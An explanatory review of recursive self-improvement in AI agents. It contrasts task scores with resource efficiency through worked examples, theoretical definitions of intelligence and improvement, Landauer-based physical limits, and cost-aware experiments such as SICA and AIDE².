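# Resource use and task performance in self-improving AI agents

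## Task performance and resource use as two measures of an agent

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is in turn better at making the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, writing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the different meanings writers have since given it. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,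 uses the term more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

Self-improvement in the broad sense already happens. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists AI systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they generate, adapt their own harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions) and, increasingly, conduct AI research. Many of these systems are agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

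Good did not specify in what respect the next machine would be better. It could get better results, or the same results with fewer resources. Task performance is the quality of an agent's results, regardless of the resources used. It is usually measured as a score or the share of tasks solved. Efficiency is useful output per unit of a resource such as compute, energy, money or time.

A single experiment can involve both measures. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The training code became more efficient because it did the same job in less time. The speed-up is also Claude's score on the test, so the increase from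 3 to 52 is an improvement in Claude's task performance. The score does not include the compute Claude used to rewrite the code.

### The resources

AI development uses compute, the number of calculations a computer carries out, for at least three purposes. Training compute creates a model, inference compute runs it, and experiment compute tests research ideas, for instance in trial training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the three as separate inputs. They define algorithmic efficiency using only training compute, as the inverse of the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple version of that measure, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

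That number doesn't measure how much compute an agent uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore focuses on inference compute, which determines how much work a population of automated researchers can do. The amounts involved may also differ greatly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

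Saving one kind of compute only partly helps with the others. An algorithm that trains models with less compute also reduces the compute needed for trial runs. But an agent that uses less compute to think may just produce ideas faster than the company can test them. How serious this is depends on whether research labour can substitute for research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. According to Tadepalli's summary, their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, so the question remains open.

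Money is a useful common unit for all these resources in a company's budget, but it is an unreliable measure of the agent. If a provider that spends $6 on computing and charges $10 cuts its price to $7, the agent will appear 30% cheaper even though it uses just as much computation. Eth and Davidson (2025) caution in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a record of how much text a dollar buys from language models of equal performance also reflects falling hardware costs and profit margins, although they believe that software accounts for the great majority of the change.

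Energy has a similar defect. The same calculations take less electricity on a newer chip, so moving an agent to new hardware lowers its energy per task without improving the agent. Conversely, a program that makes fewer calculations may save little or no energy if it moves more data in and out of memory.

Elapsed time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Ten copies of an agent working for an hour use as much compute as one copy working for ten hours, and they finish nine hours earlier if none of them has to wait for another's results. A developer can also split an efficiency gain between shorter training and a larger system. Eth and Davidson imagine two-month training runs and discoveries that make training 30 times more efficient. The developer could make the runs three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system.

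### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and uses 10 units of compute per attempt. It helps build a successor, agent B, which has two modes. B's highest-scoring mode solves 60% of the tasks at 30 units per attempt, and its low-compute mode solves 50% at 5 units per attempt. The laboratory that runs the agents has 3,000 units of compute a day.

| Agent and mode | Share solved | Units per attempt | Attempts per day | Tasks solved per day | Units per solved task |
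|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10 | 300 | 150 | 20 |
| B, best-scoring | 60% | 30 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| B, cheap | 50% | 5 | 600 | 300 | 10 |

A fixed-budget comparison looks at what two agents achieve with the same resources. With 3,000 units a day, B in its low-resource mode completes twice as many tasks as A, but B in its best-scoring mode completes fewer than half as many as A. A fixed-performance comparison looks at the resources each agent needs to reach the same result. To solve half of the tasks, A needs 10 units per attempt and B needs 5, so B is twice as efficient at that level. The two agents can't yet be compared at 60% because nobody has tried A on a larger budget.

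A leaderboard of each agent's best score would show B ahead, 60% to 50%. A reader would conclude that B is the better agent and use it in the mode that scored 60%. The laboratory's output would then drop from 150 tasks a day to 60.

This assumes that the laboratory never runs out of tasks. If only 100 arrive each day, compute is plentiful and the higher score becomes useful. A solves 50 of them using 1,000 units, while B in its best-scoring mode solves 60 using the full 3,000. B's low-compute mode would have solved 50 using 500 units, so each of the last ten takes an extra 250 units. That is hard to justify for routine bug fixes but well worth it if one of the ten is a discovery. A laboratory that can reliably check results can use less compute by running the low-compute mode on every task (500 units), then the best-scoring mode on the 50 failures (1,500 units). This solves the same 60 tasks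 using 2,000 units, provided that the best-scoring mode can solve whatever the low-compute mode can.

Eth and Davidson describe the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an improvement in cost and speed at equal quality, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an improvement in what the model could do. They note that developers are generally much more excited by improvements of the second kind.

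In recursive self-improvement, the tasks are pieces of AI research, and an agent can do them well yet contribute little to further improvement if it uses too many resources. Eth and Davidson consider an AI system that matches human experts but has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million copies of it would do the work of a few thousand people. Although the system would perform every part of the job at a human level, its effect on the pace of research would still depend on efficiency gains.

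### The curve of score against spending

One can object that the two measures are only one, because more inference compute often produces a higher score. Eth and Davidson point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do significantly better when each copy gets much more compute. B scores 50% or 60% depending on how much the laboratory spends on inference. If compute raises scores so readily, then any efficiency gain can be turned into a performance gain by using the saved compute, and a high score may show little more than that the agent was given a lot of compute.

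An agent's score is hard to interpret without its budget, because the same agent can score differently when it spends more or less. Its performance is therefore better described by a curve than by a single point, with score on the vertical axis and spending per task on the horizontal axis. A larger budget moves the agent along its curve without improving the agent. A real improvement shifts the curve, so that the successor scores higher on the same budget or reaches the same score on a smaller one.

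In the example, B's curve passes through 50% at 5 units and 60% at 30 units, and A's passes through 50% at 10 units. The curves differ because B reaches 50% with half as many units as A. If the laboratory had published only A's result at 10 units and B's at 30, readers could not have told whether the agent had improved. A might also solve 60% with 30 units. The two curves might then coincide, and B's higher score would come only from using three times as many units.

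The shape of the curve matters too. Repeated attempts are a simple way of spending more. Suppose that an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, and that a reliable check picks out a correct answer. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, but if *p* is zero, more attempts don't help. On a mixed set of tasks, the score therefore rises with extra attempts until the only tasks left are ones the agent practically never solves. A change that halves the resources used per attempt lets the agent reach the same score with half the resources, but it doesn't raise this plateau. The plateau rises only if the successor has some real chance of solving tasks that its predecessor failed every time.

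Tadepalli thinks much research work lies above the plateau, and argues this by analogy with human researchers. In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the paper's model gives each AI system a difficulty level above which it cannot do any task, however much compute it has.

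That sharp limit is assumed rather than measured, and the real one is probably more gradual. An agent that solves a task once in a million attempts needs about 2.3 million attempts for a 90% chance of solving it, so the task is possible in principle but impossible for most purposes. A flat stretch of curve also can't prove that a task is permanently out of reach, because it covers only the budgets that were tested. A fixed-performance comparison above the plateau can therefore show only that the older agent needs more than the largest of those budgets.

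The objection therefore holds where the curve slopes, because score and spending trade off there, but fails where the curve is flat. Two curves can also cross, which complicates any single ranking. One agent may be better on small budgets and worse on large ones, so which agent is better depends on the budget available.

### Where the line falls

Researchers who distinguish two kinds of software progress disagree on where to divide them. Software progress is everything that improves AI other than more or better hardware, such as new algorithms, better training data and better harnesses.

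Eth and Davidson define an efficiency improvement as a new system that uses less computing power to do approximately what earlier systems did. They define a capability improvement as a system that does things earlier systems could not do at all, or does the old things more competently. Tadepalli counts better performance on old tasks as efficiency instead. He defines efficiency as useful output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, and counts better quality as more output. Capability is then only the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, for which "automated task share" is a clearer name.

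| Change in the software | Eth and Davidson | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Same results for less inference compute | Efficiency | Efficiency |
| Better code, at the same cost, from a system that already writes code | Capability | Efficiency |
| A research task that AI could not do before | Capability | Capability |
| Better choice of research directions than the best humans, by a system that already chose them | Capability | Efficiency |
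| Same model for less training compute | Efficiency | Outside the model; at most a proxy |

If a new agent raises the score on 100 research tasks from 50% to 60% at no extra cost, the gain could have come about in two ways. The old agent may have solved the same 50 tasks every time and never the others, and the new one solves ten more. Or the old agent may have solved each of the 100 tasks on half of its attempts, and the new one solves each on 60%. Eth and Davidson would count either change as a capability gain. For Tadepalli, the first raises the automated task share from 50% to 60%, while the second leaves the share unchanged and raises efficiency by 20%. Because the benchmark score is 60% in both cases, Tadepalli's classification requires results for each task, as well as a threshold for how often an agent must succeed before a task counts as automated. In the second case, the old agent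 had already automated all 100 tasks if the threshold is 50%, but none if it is 80%.

Eth and Davidson admit that the line they draw between efficiency and capability improvements is "fuzzy". A developer who learns to train models more efficiently can use the savings to train a larger model, and larger models tend to have new abilities, so a careless count could include the same discovery twice. They avoid much of this problem by measuring both kinds of improvement in one unit. A capability improvement "doubles" software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Because both kinds of gain go into the same sum, the position of the line hardly affects the total, and rapid progress of one kind can make up for slow progress of the other.

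Tadepalli rejects that exchange rate for tasks that AI cannot do at all, and keeps two separate measures instead of combining them into a total. In the growth model, each has to grow fast enough by itself. Within a task, Tadepalli accepts the exchange and treats a system that does the task superbly as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost. Tadepalli concedes that this is the same swap of quality for quantity that the example of Radford and the students was meant to discredit, but defends it as more palatable for one task than for research as a whole. That is probably true for writing test code, but when choosing which research direction to pursue, a thousand adequate choices may not be worth one excellent choice. Tadepalli names this as a limitation, since the model leaves out any explosion that superhuman research judgement might drive.

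The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related criticism of growth models that track only the computational efficiency of AI. He argues that they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion of labour, and so give at best a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. This criticism has less force against a definition of efficiency that includes quality, but measurements of efficiency can still miss gains in quality. Tadepalli's main evidence on efficiency is the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. This measure records a gain in quality only if the older system could have reached the same score by using more compute. If the new system writes code that the old one would not have produced with any amount of compute, there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and the measure misses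 the improvement.

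## Theoretical accounts of self-improvement that count resources

Some definitions of intelligence divide what a system achieves by the resources it uses. They differ in which resources they count, and that choice determines which changes to an agent are improvements.

### Definitions that divide by resources

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simple version in a 2008 essay, "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization". He starts from optimisation power, which depends on how rare an outcome the system brings about. Suppose that only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, by the system's own preferences, as the one it achieves. Its optimisation power is then log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Intelligence is

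optimisation power / resources used,

provided that the system can do this in many different domains. Yudkowsky did not fix a unit for the resources, so time, computation and materials could all qualify. Natural selection, which needed a vast number of generations to produce an eye, has a lot of optimisation power but little intelligence by this definition.

Ben Goertzel, another AI theorist, wrote a more exact formula in 2010. He built on universal intelligence, a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. As Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out, Legg and Hutter do not count the agent's own computation. Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" does:

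Σ *ν*(*μ*) · *γ*(*g*, *μ*) · *V* / *Q*.

Here *ν*(*μ*) is the weight of environment *μ*, *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment, *V* is how well the agent achieves the goal, and *Q* is a single number combining the computing time, memory and energy the agent uses to do so. If *Q* varies between runs, Goertzel averages over its distribution.

A ratio of this kind should be used with a required level of performance or a budget. It ranks the two agents in the earlier example sensibly, giving 0.10 to agent B's low-compute mode, 0.05 to agent A and 0.02 to B's best-scoring mode. But an agent that solves only 1% of the tasks, at 0.05 units each, would get 0.20 and rank first, even though it would be useless for any work that needs the other 99%.

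François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, counts information in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula is in essence

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over the tasks in question and over the possible courses of training. Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. A program that reaches a given level of chess after a million games is therefore less intelligent than one that starts with the same knowledge and gets there after a thousand. Computation does not appear in the formula. If the second program thinks a hundred times longer about each game, its intelligence by this measure is unchanged. Chollet discusses computation,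 time and energy as further kinds of efficiency that one could add.

A self-improving agent uses resources both to learn a skill and to apply it, and it can need few for one and many for the other. Goertzel's *Q* covers the resources used to achieve a goal, while Chollet's denominator covers the information needed to become able to achieve it.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, combines them in one calculation. The machine is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own software and its goal. The goal is a utility, usually the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life. It carries out a rewrite only if it can prove that

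utility if it switches now > utility if it carries on as it is.

Installing a rewrite takes time that the machine could spend earning reward. Suppose the machine earns one unit of reward an hour and has 500 hours left. A rewrite would take 10 hours to install and raise hourly reward by 5%. Switching yields 490 × 1.05 = 514.5 units, against 500 for carrying on, so the machine switches if it finds the proof. With 100 hours left, the same rewrite yields 94.5 units against 100, so the machine keeps its current code. Carrying on includes further searching, so a rewrite must also yield more than the machine could expect from finding a better one soon.

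The comparison excludes time already spent on the search, because no decision can recover it. At the start, the designer controls how long the search runs by dividing the machine's time between proof search and ordinary work. Lu (2026) notes in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that the proof searcher is part of the software the machine can rewrite, so the machine may later change that arrangement. A faster search method has to pass the same test as any other change.

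The Gödel machine accounts for resources thoroughly, but only for improvements whose value it can prove in advance. Usually, no one can prove that a new training method or set of instructions for a language model will be worthwhile, because the benefit depends on data and on a model that no one can describe in axioms. Developers instead try the change and measure its effect.

### A criterion based on the cost of the next improvement

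Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether each system in a series makes the next improvement with less work than its predecessor did. Work means the operations a system carries out, counted by a fixed rule. A system's "grasp" of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach within each limit on work. A system with low grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work.

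Grasp resembles the curve of score against resource use, but it also requires that the systems compared receive the same amount of outside information. Sunehag gives the example of searching for a secret string of *n* bits by testing every candidate. A 20-bit string may need 1,048,576 tests, but 1,024 are enough if the user supplies ten of the bits. Someone who did not know about the hint would credit the program with a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

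Improving a system is also a task, so it too has a least amount of work. Sunehag calls a step a "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions:

- The old system must have helped to produce the new one. Changing some part of the old system must change how the new one comes about.
- The new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than the old one needed. Alternatively, it must be able to make a greater improvement than the old one could, given the same work and information.

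Recursive self-improvement is a chain of such steps, with the same evaluator and counting rule throughout.

Each improvement is measured relative to the system that made it, because a fixed target is easier to reach from a higher score. Suppose a system scores 50, its successor scores 58, and the target is 60. The successor will probably reach the target with much less work, but it has only two points to go, so this does not show that it has become better at making ten-point improvements.

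For example, a catalogue lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order, and a program has to find 0000. The program divides the entries by their first bit, takes the group that begins with 0, divides that group by the second bit, and continues until only 0000 is left. It keeps the groups it sets aside, so when it later looks for 1000, it can start from the eight entries that begin with 1.

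| Round | Word sought | Sizes of the groups divided | Words it can now find within 37 instructions | Instructions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 16, 8, 4, 2 | 2 | 735 |
| 2 | 1000 | 8, 4, 2 | 4 | 598 |
| 3 | 1100 | 4, 2 | 6 | 525 |
| 4 | 1110 | 2 | 8 | 484 |

Dividing a group of *m* entries takes 8*m* + 9 instructions. Every round also needs 459 instructions to follow the word, keep records, and write out the old and new states. Round 1 therefore takes 459 + 137 + 73 + 41 + 25 = 735 instructions. Round 2 skips the 137 instructions for the first division because round 1 has already made it. Undoing that division brings round 2 back up to 735, which confirms where the saving came from.

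Each round makes the same improvement (two more words that the program can find quickly) and takes fewer instructions than the one before. The first three rounds therefore meet the criterion, and the program counts as a recursive self-improver, though a very limited one. The reductions shrink from 137 to 73 to 41 instructions, no further division could remove the fixed 459, and the procedure stops after round 4.

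The same limit applies to savings on any improvement of fixed size. If a system needs *w* steps to make the improvement, and each successor needs at least one step fewer, there can be at most *w* − 1 reductions in a row. To continue beyond that, the chain of self-improvement must move to larger improvements or allow a different amount of outside information.

#### Applying the criterion to real agents

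The minimum work a task requires is hard to establish. One successful run shows that the task needs no more work than that run used, but a lower bound requires an argument about every possible successful run. For language models, whose results vary from run to run, Sunehag instead uses the budget that gives a stated chance of success, which experimenters can measure. For example, if a successor raises the success rate per attempt from 10% to 40%, the attempts needed for a 90% chance of success fall from 22 to five.

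The word "comparable" is a more serious problem. Gains in the catalogue can be compared by counting words, but in AI research someone has to decide whether a 1% gain in a strong model is the same size as a 1% gain in a weak one, and the conclusion can depend on that decision. Anthropic's test of how much each Claude model speeds up training code can't settle the matter, because every model starts from code it is given rather than from the system that built it.

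Building the means of improvement also uses resources. If a tool takes 1,000 units of work to build and 10 units per task to maintain, and saves 30 units on each task, it takes 50 tasks to recover the work of building it. Sunehag also describes a tool that saves one unit of work on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the rest. Its total saving keeps growing, but so slowly that any constant upkeep per task eventually adds up to more.

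Progress can speed up without meeting the criterion. An AI company may use ten times as much machine work to halve the time its researchers spend on each new model. If researcher time is the bottleneck, new models will arrive sooner even though each one takes more work in total. Sunehag therefore counts human and machine work separately. On this account, faster releases are weak evidence that AI systems have become more efficient at improving AI.

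### What self-revision cannot change

Lu asks whether an agent that keeps rewriting itself can become able to solve problems that it previously could not solve even in principle. The theory treats all the agent's sources of answers, such as a database, a teacher or an environment, as one resource, *A*. The class C(*A*) contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to *A* can solve correctly on all inputs, with no limit on time or memory.

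According to the closure result, self-revision never enables an agent to solve a problem outside C(*A*). Suppose an agent revises its solver, its tests and its revision procedure, and the whole process ends with correct answers to every instance of a problem. A single fixed program could simulate this process step by step, consulting *A* whenever the agent does. That program would solve the problem, so the problem was already in C(*A*). Therefore, no amount of self-revision lets the agent decide, for every program that can consult *A*, whether that program halts.

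This is a weak limit on practical progress, as Lu stresses. The result treats a program that takes a century to answer and one that takes a second as equivalent, so it puts no bound on efficiency. An agent could keep adding answers to a table and respond instantly to more and more questions while staying within the same class. The result doesn't limit benchmark scores either, because a program can store the answers to any finite benchmark with fixed answers, which places that benchmark in C(*A*). Access to new outside information can also enlarge *A*. Finally, the result covers only exact answers, while most useful AI work is approximate.

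Lu studies practical gains by measuring expected performance for a given deployment budget, set of tasks and amount of outside help. To compare two procedures for improving agents, an experimenter must start both with the same agents, access to resources and improvement budget, then compare the agents they produce. The improvement budget must include the resources used to find and test changes. Otherwise, a procedure could look better only because it used more resources in the search.

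In an experiment in the same paper, a program had to learn an unknown rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. Every version asked exactly 12 questions, but in a different order, which affects how many future inputs the program can answer with certainty before the questioning ends. After the common kinds of input changed, a program that never revised its list of questions had already settled 9% of inputs on average, compared with 50% for one that did.

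The self-revising program achieved a fivefold gain over the frozen program, but it performed worse and used more resources than a simple rule with no self-improvement. The rule, which always picked the most useful next question for the current sample, reached 53%. It looked at sample inputs 768 times per episode, while the self-revising program did so 49,920 times, and it ran in about 0.5 milliseconds, against 4.7. A study that omitted the simple rule would have reported self-revision as a success. The task is tiny and artificial, so the result provides little evidence about AI research.

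### How far efficiency can rise

The 12 questions in that experiment are also the minimum for any deterministic learner that must be able to identify every rule, however it revises itself. There were 4,096 possible rules, and 11 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2,048. Such results, called complexity lower bounds, limit efficiency on particular problems. Sunehag proves another for a manager who must match workers to roles by trial, where each worker suits exactly one role. With ten workers, the worst case needs 45 trials, and testing the candidates for each role in turn never takes more.

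A lower bound holds only for the problem as stated. If the workers' records revealed who could do what, the manager might need no trials. People can also mistake the resources a familiar method uses for the resources the problem requires. Sunehag describes a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell repeatedly adds its right-hand neighbour's value, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Simulating 1,024 steps to find the final value of one cell takes 524,800 updates. A short program gets the same value by adding the starting values of that cell and the one 1,024 places to its right. Most tasks in AI research have no known lower bound, so nobody can tell how much of their present resource use is avoidable.

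#### The physical floor

Whatever program a computer runs, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This physical limit, known as Landauer's principle, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature.

The gap between current chips and this floor depends on what an operation erases. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers uses roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That power and speed are close to the peak figures Nvidia has published for its Blackwell generation. The calculation assumes that the chip is fully busy, and it ignores cooling and the rest of the data centre.

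| Bits erased per operation (assumed) | Minimum energy per operation | Chip's energy as a multiple of the minimum | Doublings of efficiency left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 170 million | 27 |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 11 million | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 170,000 | 17 |

Ordinary arithmetic erases more than one bit, since it turns two 16-bit numbers into one. A thousand erased bits is a guess for a conventional circuit that discards information at most of its logic gates. The chip therefore probably uses between a hundred thousand and ten million times the minimum energy. Engineers will meet other obstacles before they reach that minimum, because fast, reliable switching and moving data along wires both take more energy. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the figures in the table.

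Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use Landauer's principle to calculate an upper limit on how fast AI could improve. They begin with the power supplied to a data centre and subtract electrical losses, cooling and power that does no useful switching. Suppose a 100-megawatt site delivers 90% of its power to the equipment, uses a fifth of that for cooling, and uses half of the remainder for useful switching. That leaves 36 megawatts, which could erase at most about 1.3 × 10²⁸ bits a second. Multiplying this rate by the greatest gain in capability that erasing one bit can produce gives the limit, *φ*.

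No physical law fixes the gain per bit. It depends on the algorithms, which are exactly what a self-improving system would change. The model therefore includes a second factor, Φ(*I*), for the effect of present capability *I* on further progress:

d*I*/d*t* ≤ Φ(*I*) · *φ*.

Anbar Jafari and colleagues prove that capability, *I*, can't become infinite in a finite time if *φ* stays bounded and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to *I*. With Φ(*I*) = *I*, growth is at most exponential. The theorem doesn't apply when Φ(*I*) = *I*². In that case, if *I* starts at 1, *φ* is 1 per year and capability grows as fast as the model allows, it becomes infinite after one year, even though the power supply never increases. A power limit alone therefore doesn't rule out a runaway in this model. Ruling one out also requires a disputed assumption about how strongly capability feeds back into progress.

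Physics limits how much information a region of space can store and how fast a given amount of energy can process it, so nothing in a real data centre could become infinite. But these limits are so remote that growth could change the world long before approaching them.

#### Whether the limits affect forecasts

Energy efficiency would have to double 17 to 27 times to reach the limit set by Landauer's principle. That would take 17 to 27 years if efficiency doubled every year, or about six to nine years if it doubled every four months. The principle therefore does not usefully constrain forecasts for the next two or three years, but it does rule out extending a fast trend for several decades with conventional chips.

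It has even less bearing on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while hardware stays fixed. The limit there is the smallest number of operations that a task needs, and nobody knows that number for AI research. The training compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. This shows that the early methods were far from optimal, but not how many doublings remain.

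Task scores have much less room to improve. An agent that solves 80% of a benchmark can raise its score by only a quarter, while the resources it uses per task might still fall a thousandfold. Once two agents both solve every task, their scores no longer distinguish them, but the amount of work each needs still can. This limit comes from the benchmark, so a harder one restores the room for improvement. Sunehag proves that, for any single system whose possible runs within given limits can be listed, there is a test with unlimited levels in which the work required keeps rising. Someone still has to write such a test for tasks that matter. Until then, scores that level off near 100% may reflect only the limit of the benchmark.

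## Experiments on self-improving agents that record cost and accuracy

Developers often build a self-improving agent by leaving the language model unchanged and letting the agent edit its own harness, which includes its code and instructions. The agent proposes a change, the changed version attempts a set of test tasks, and the change stays if the results improve. A change can raise or lower the resources that the agent uses on each task. Proposing and testing changes also uses resources, even when a change fails. An experiment therefore has to record the scores, the resources used on each task, and the resources used to propose and test changes to show whether self-improvement saved anything.

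### Making cost part of the goal

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) rewarded their agent, SICA, for saving money and time as well as for solving problems. SICA keeps an archive of its earlier versions and their results. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then works through the benchmark problems, and its results are added to the archive. Because the same program solves the problems and edits the code, a version that is better at coding should also be better at making the next version.

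The best version is the one with the highest utility:

0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds).

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. Costs above $10 count as $10, and a version that hits the 300-second limit loses half its utility. With these weights, raising the score by ten percentage points adds as much utility as saving $2 or one minute per problem.

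SICA ran for 15 rounds, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 17% to 53%.

| Version | SWE-bench score | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17% | $1.91 | 130 s | 240,000 |
| Round 12 | 44% | $1.58 | 104 s | 260,000 |
| Round 14 | 53% | $2.20 | 117 s | 250,000 |
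| Round 15 | 51% | $1.70 | 115 s | 300,000 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The cost, time and token figures are averages over SWE-bench and three other sets of coding problems, so they don't show the cost of SWE-bench alone.

SICA clearly improved and became about a tenth faster, but its cost per problem varied between versions. Round 14 cost 15% more than the starting version and round 15 cost 11% less, although the scores of these two rounds differed by only one problem in 50. Round 15 cost less despite using 25% more tokens than the starting version, which is possible because tokens have different prices. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed, and SICA also used a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for some of its reasoning.

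Some of the rise in score came from the agent working faster. The first version could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, which was slow, but the agent soon wrote itself tools for changing a few lines at a time. Each problem had a 300-second limit, so working faster could let the agent solve problems it would otherwise have run out of time on. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to such features as these tools, and suspect that the short limit made the starting score understate the model's ability. With a longer limit, the same changes might have raised the score less.

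SICA improved little on mathematics and science questions, where o3-mini was already strong, scoring 87% and 79% respectively on its own. The full agent averaged 76% across the two tests at the start, often just passing the question to o3-mini, so the harness added work without improving accuracy.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a similar system that evaluates its agents by benchmark score without accounting for cost. Over 80 rounds, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Some changes, such as a tool for viewing part of a file instead of all of it, probably saved tokens. Others used more, such as making several attempts at a problem and asking a model to pick the best. The 30-point rise therefore reflects both a better agent and a bigger budget, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

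### Holding the budget fixed

An experimenter can prevent this by giving every version the same budget. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* for AIDE², a system built at Weco AI. Its agents do small pieces of AI research, such as training a model to reach a target or improving another agent's harness. On each task, an agent keeps editing a program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on tokens and on running the programs it writes. It then submits one program, which the experimenters score on data the agent has never seen.

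In an outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces it only if its average score on the hidden data is higher. Hiding the data mattered, because about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best on the data the agents could see.

This comparison gives both versions the same budget, so a higher score is an efficiency gain. The new version can raise its score by using less of the budget on each attempt and so making more attempts.

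Srikanth and colleagues required several improvements from a single run, since a single improvement could be luck. In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two other complete runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites. Because the system had used these grades to select its agents, the researchers also tested them on four benchmarks not used for selection.

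| Benchmark | Initial agent | Final agent | Human-built agent | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 | $5 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | $5 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | $15 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9% | 19.9 ± 1.1% | 19.6 ± 1.0% | 100 steps |

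The ranges are one standard error either way. The final agent beat the initial one on all four benchmarks, but its lead over the human-built agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench. The gap is about as large as the uncertainty on MLE-Bench and almost zero on FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. FML-Bench limited steps instead of dollars, so the gain there isn't strictly a gain at fixed cost.

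Much of the improvement probably came from shorter prompts. The initial agent copied the full history of its attempts into its main prompts, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were typically about one-seventh as long on MLE-Bench and one-fiftieth as long on ALE-Bench. The initial agent also always refined its highest-scoring program, while the final agent divided its effort among five strategies and regularly tried a new strategy on its best program. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes mattered most.

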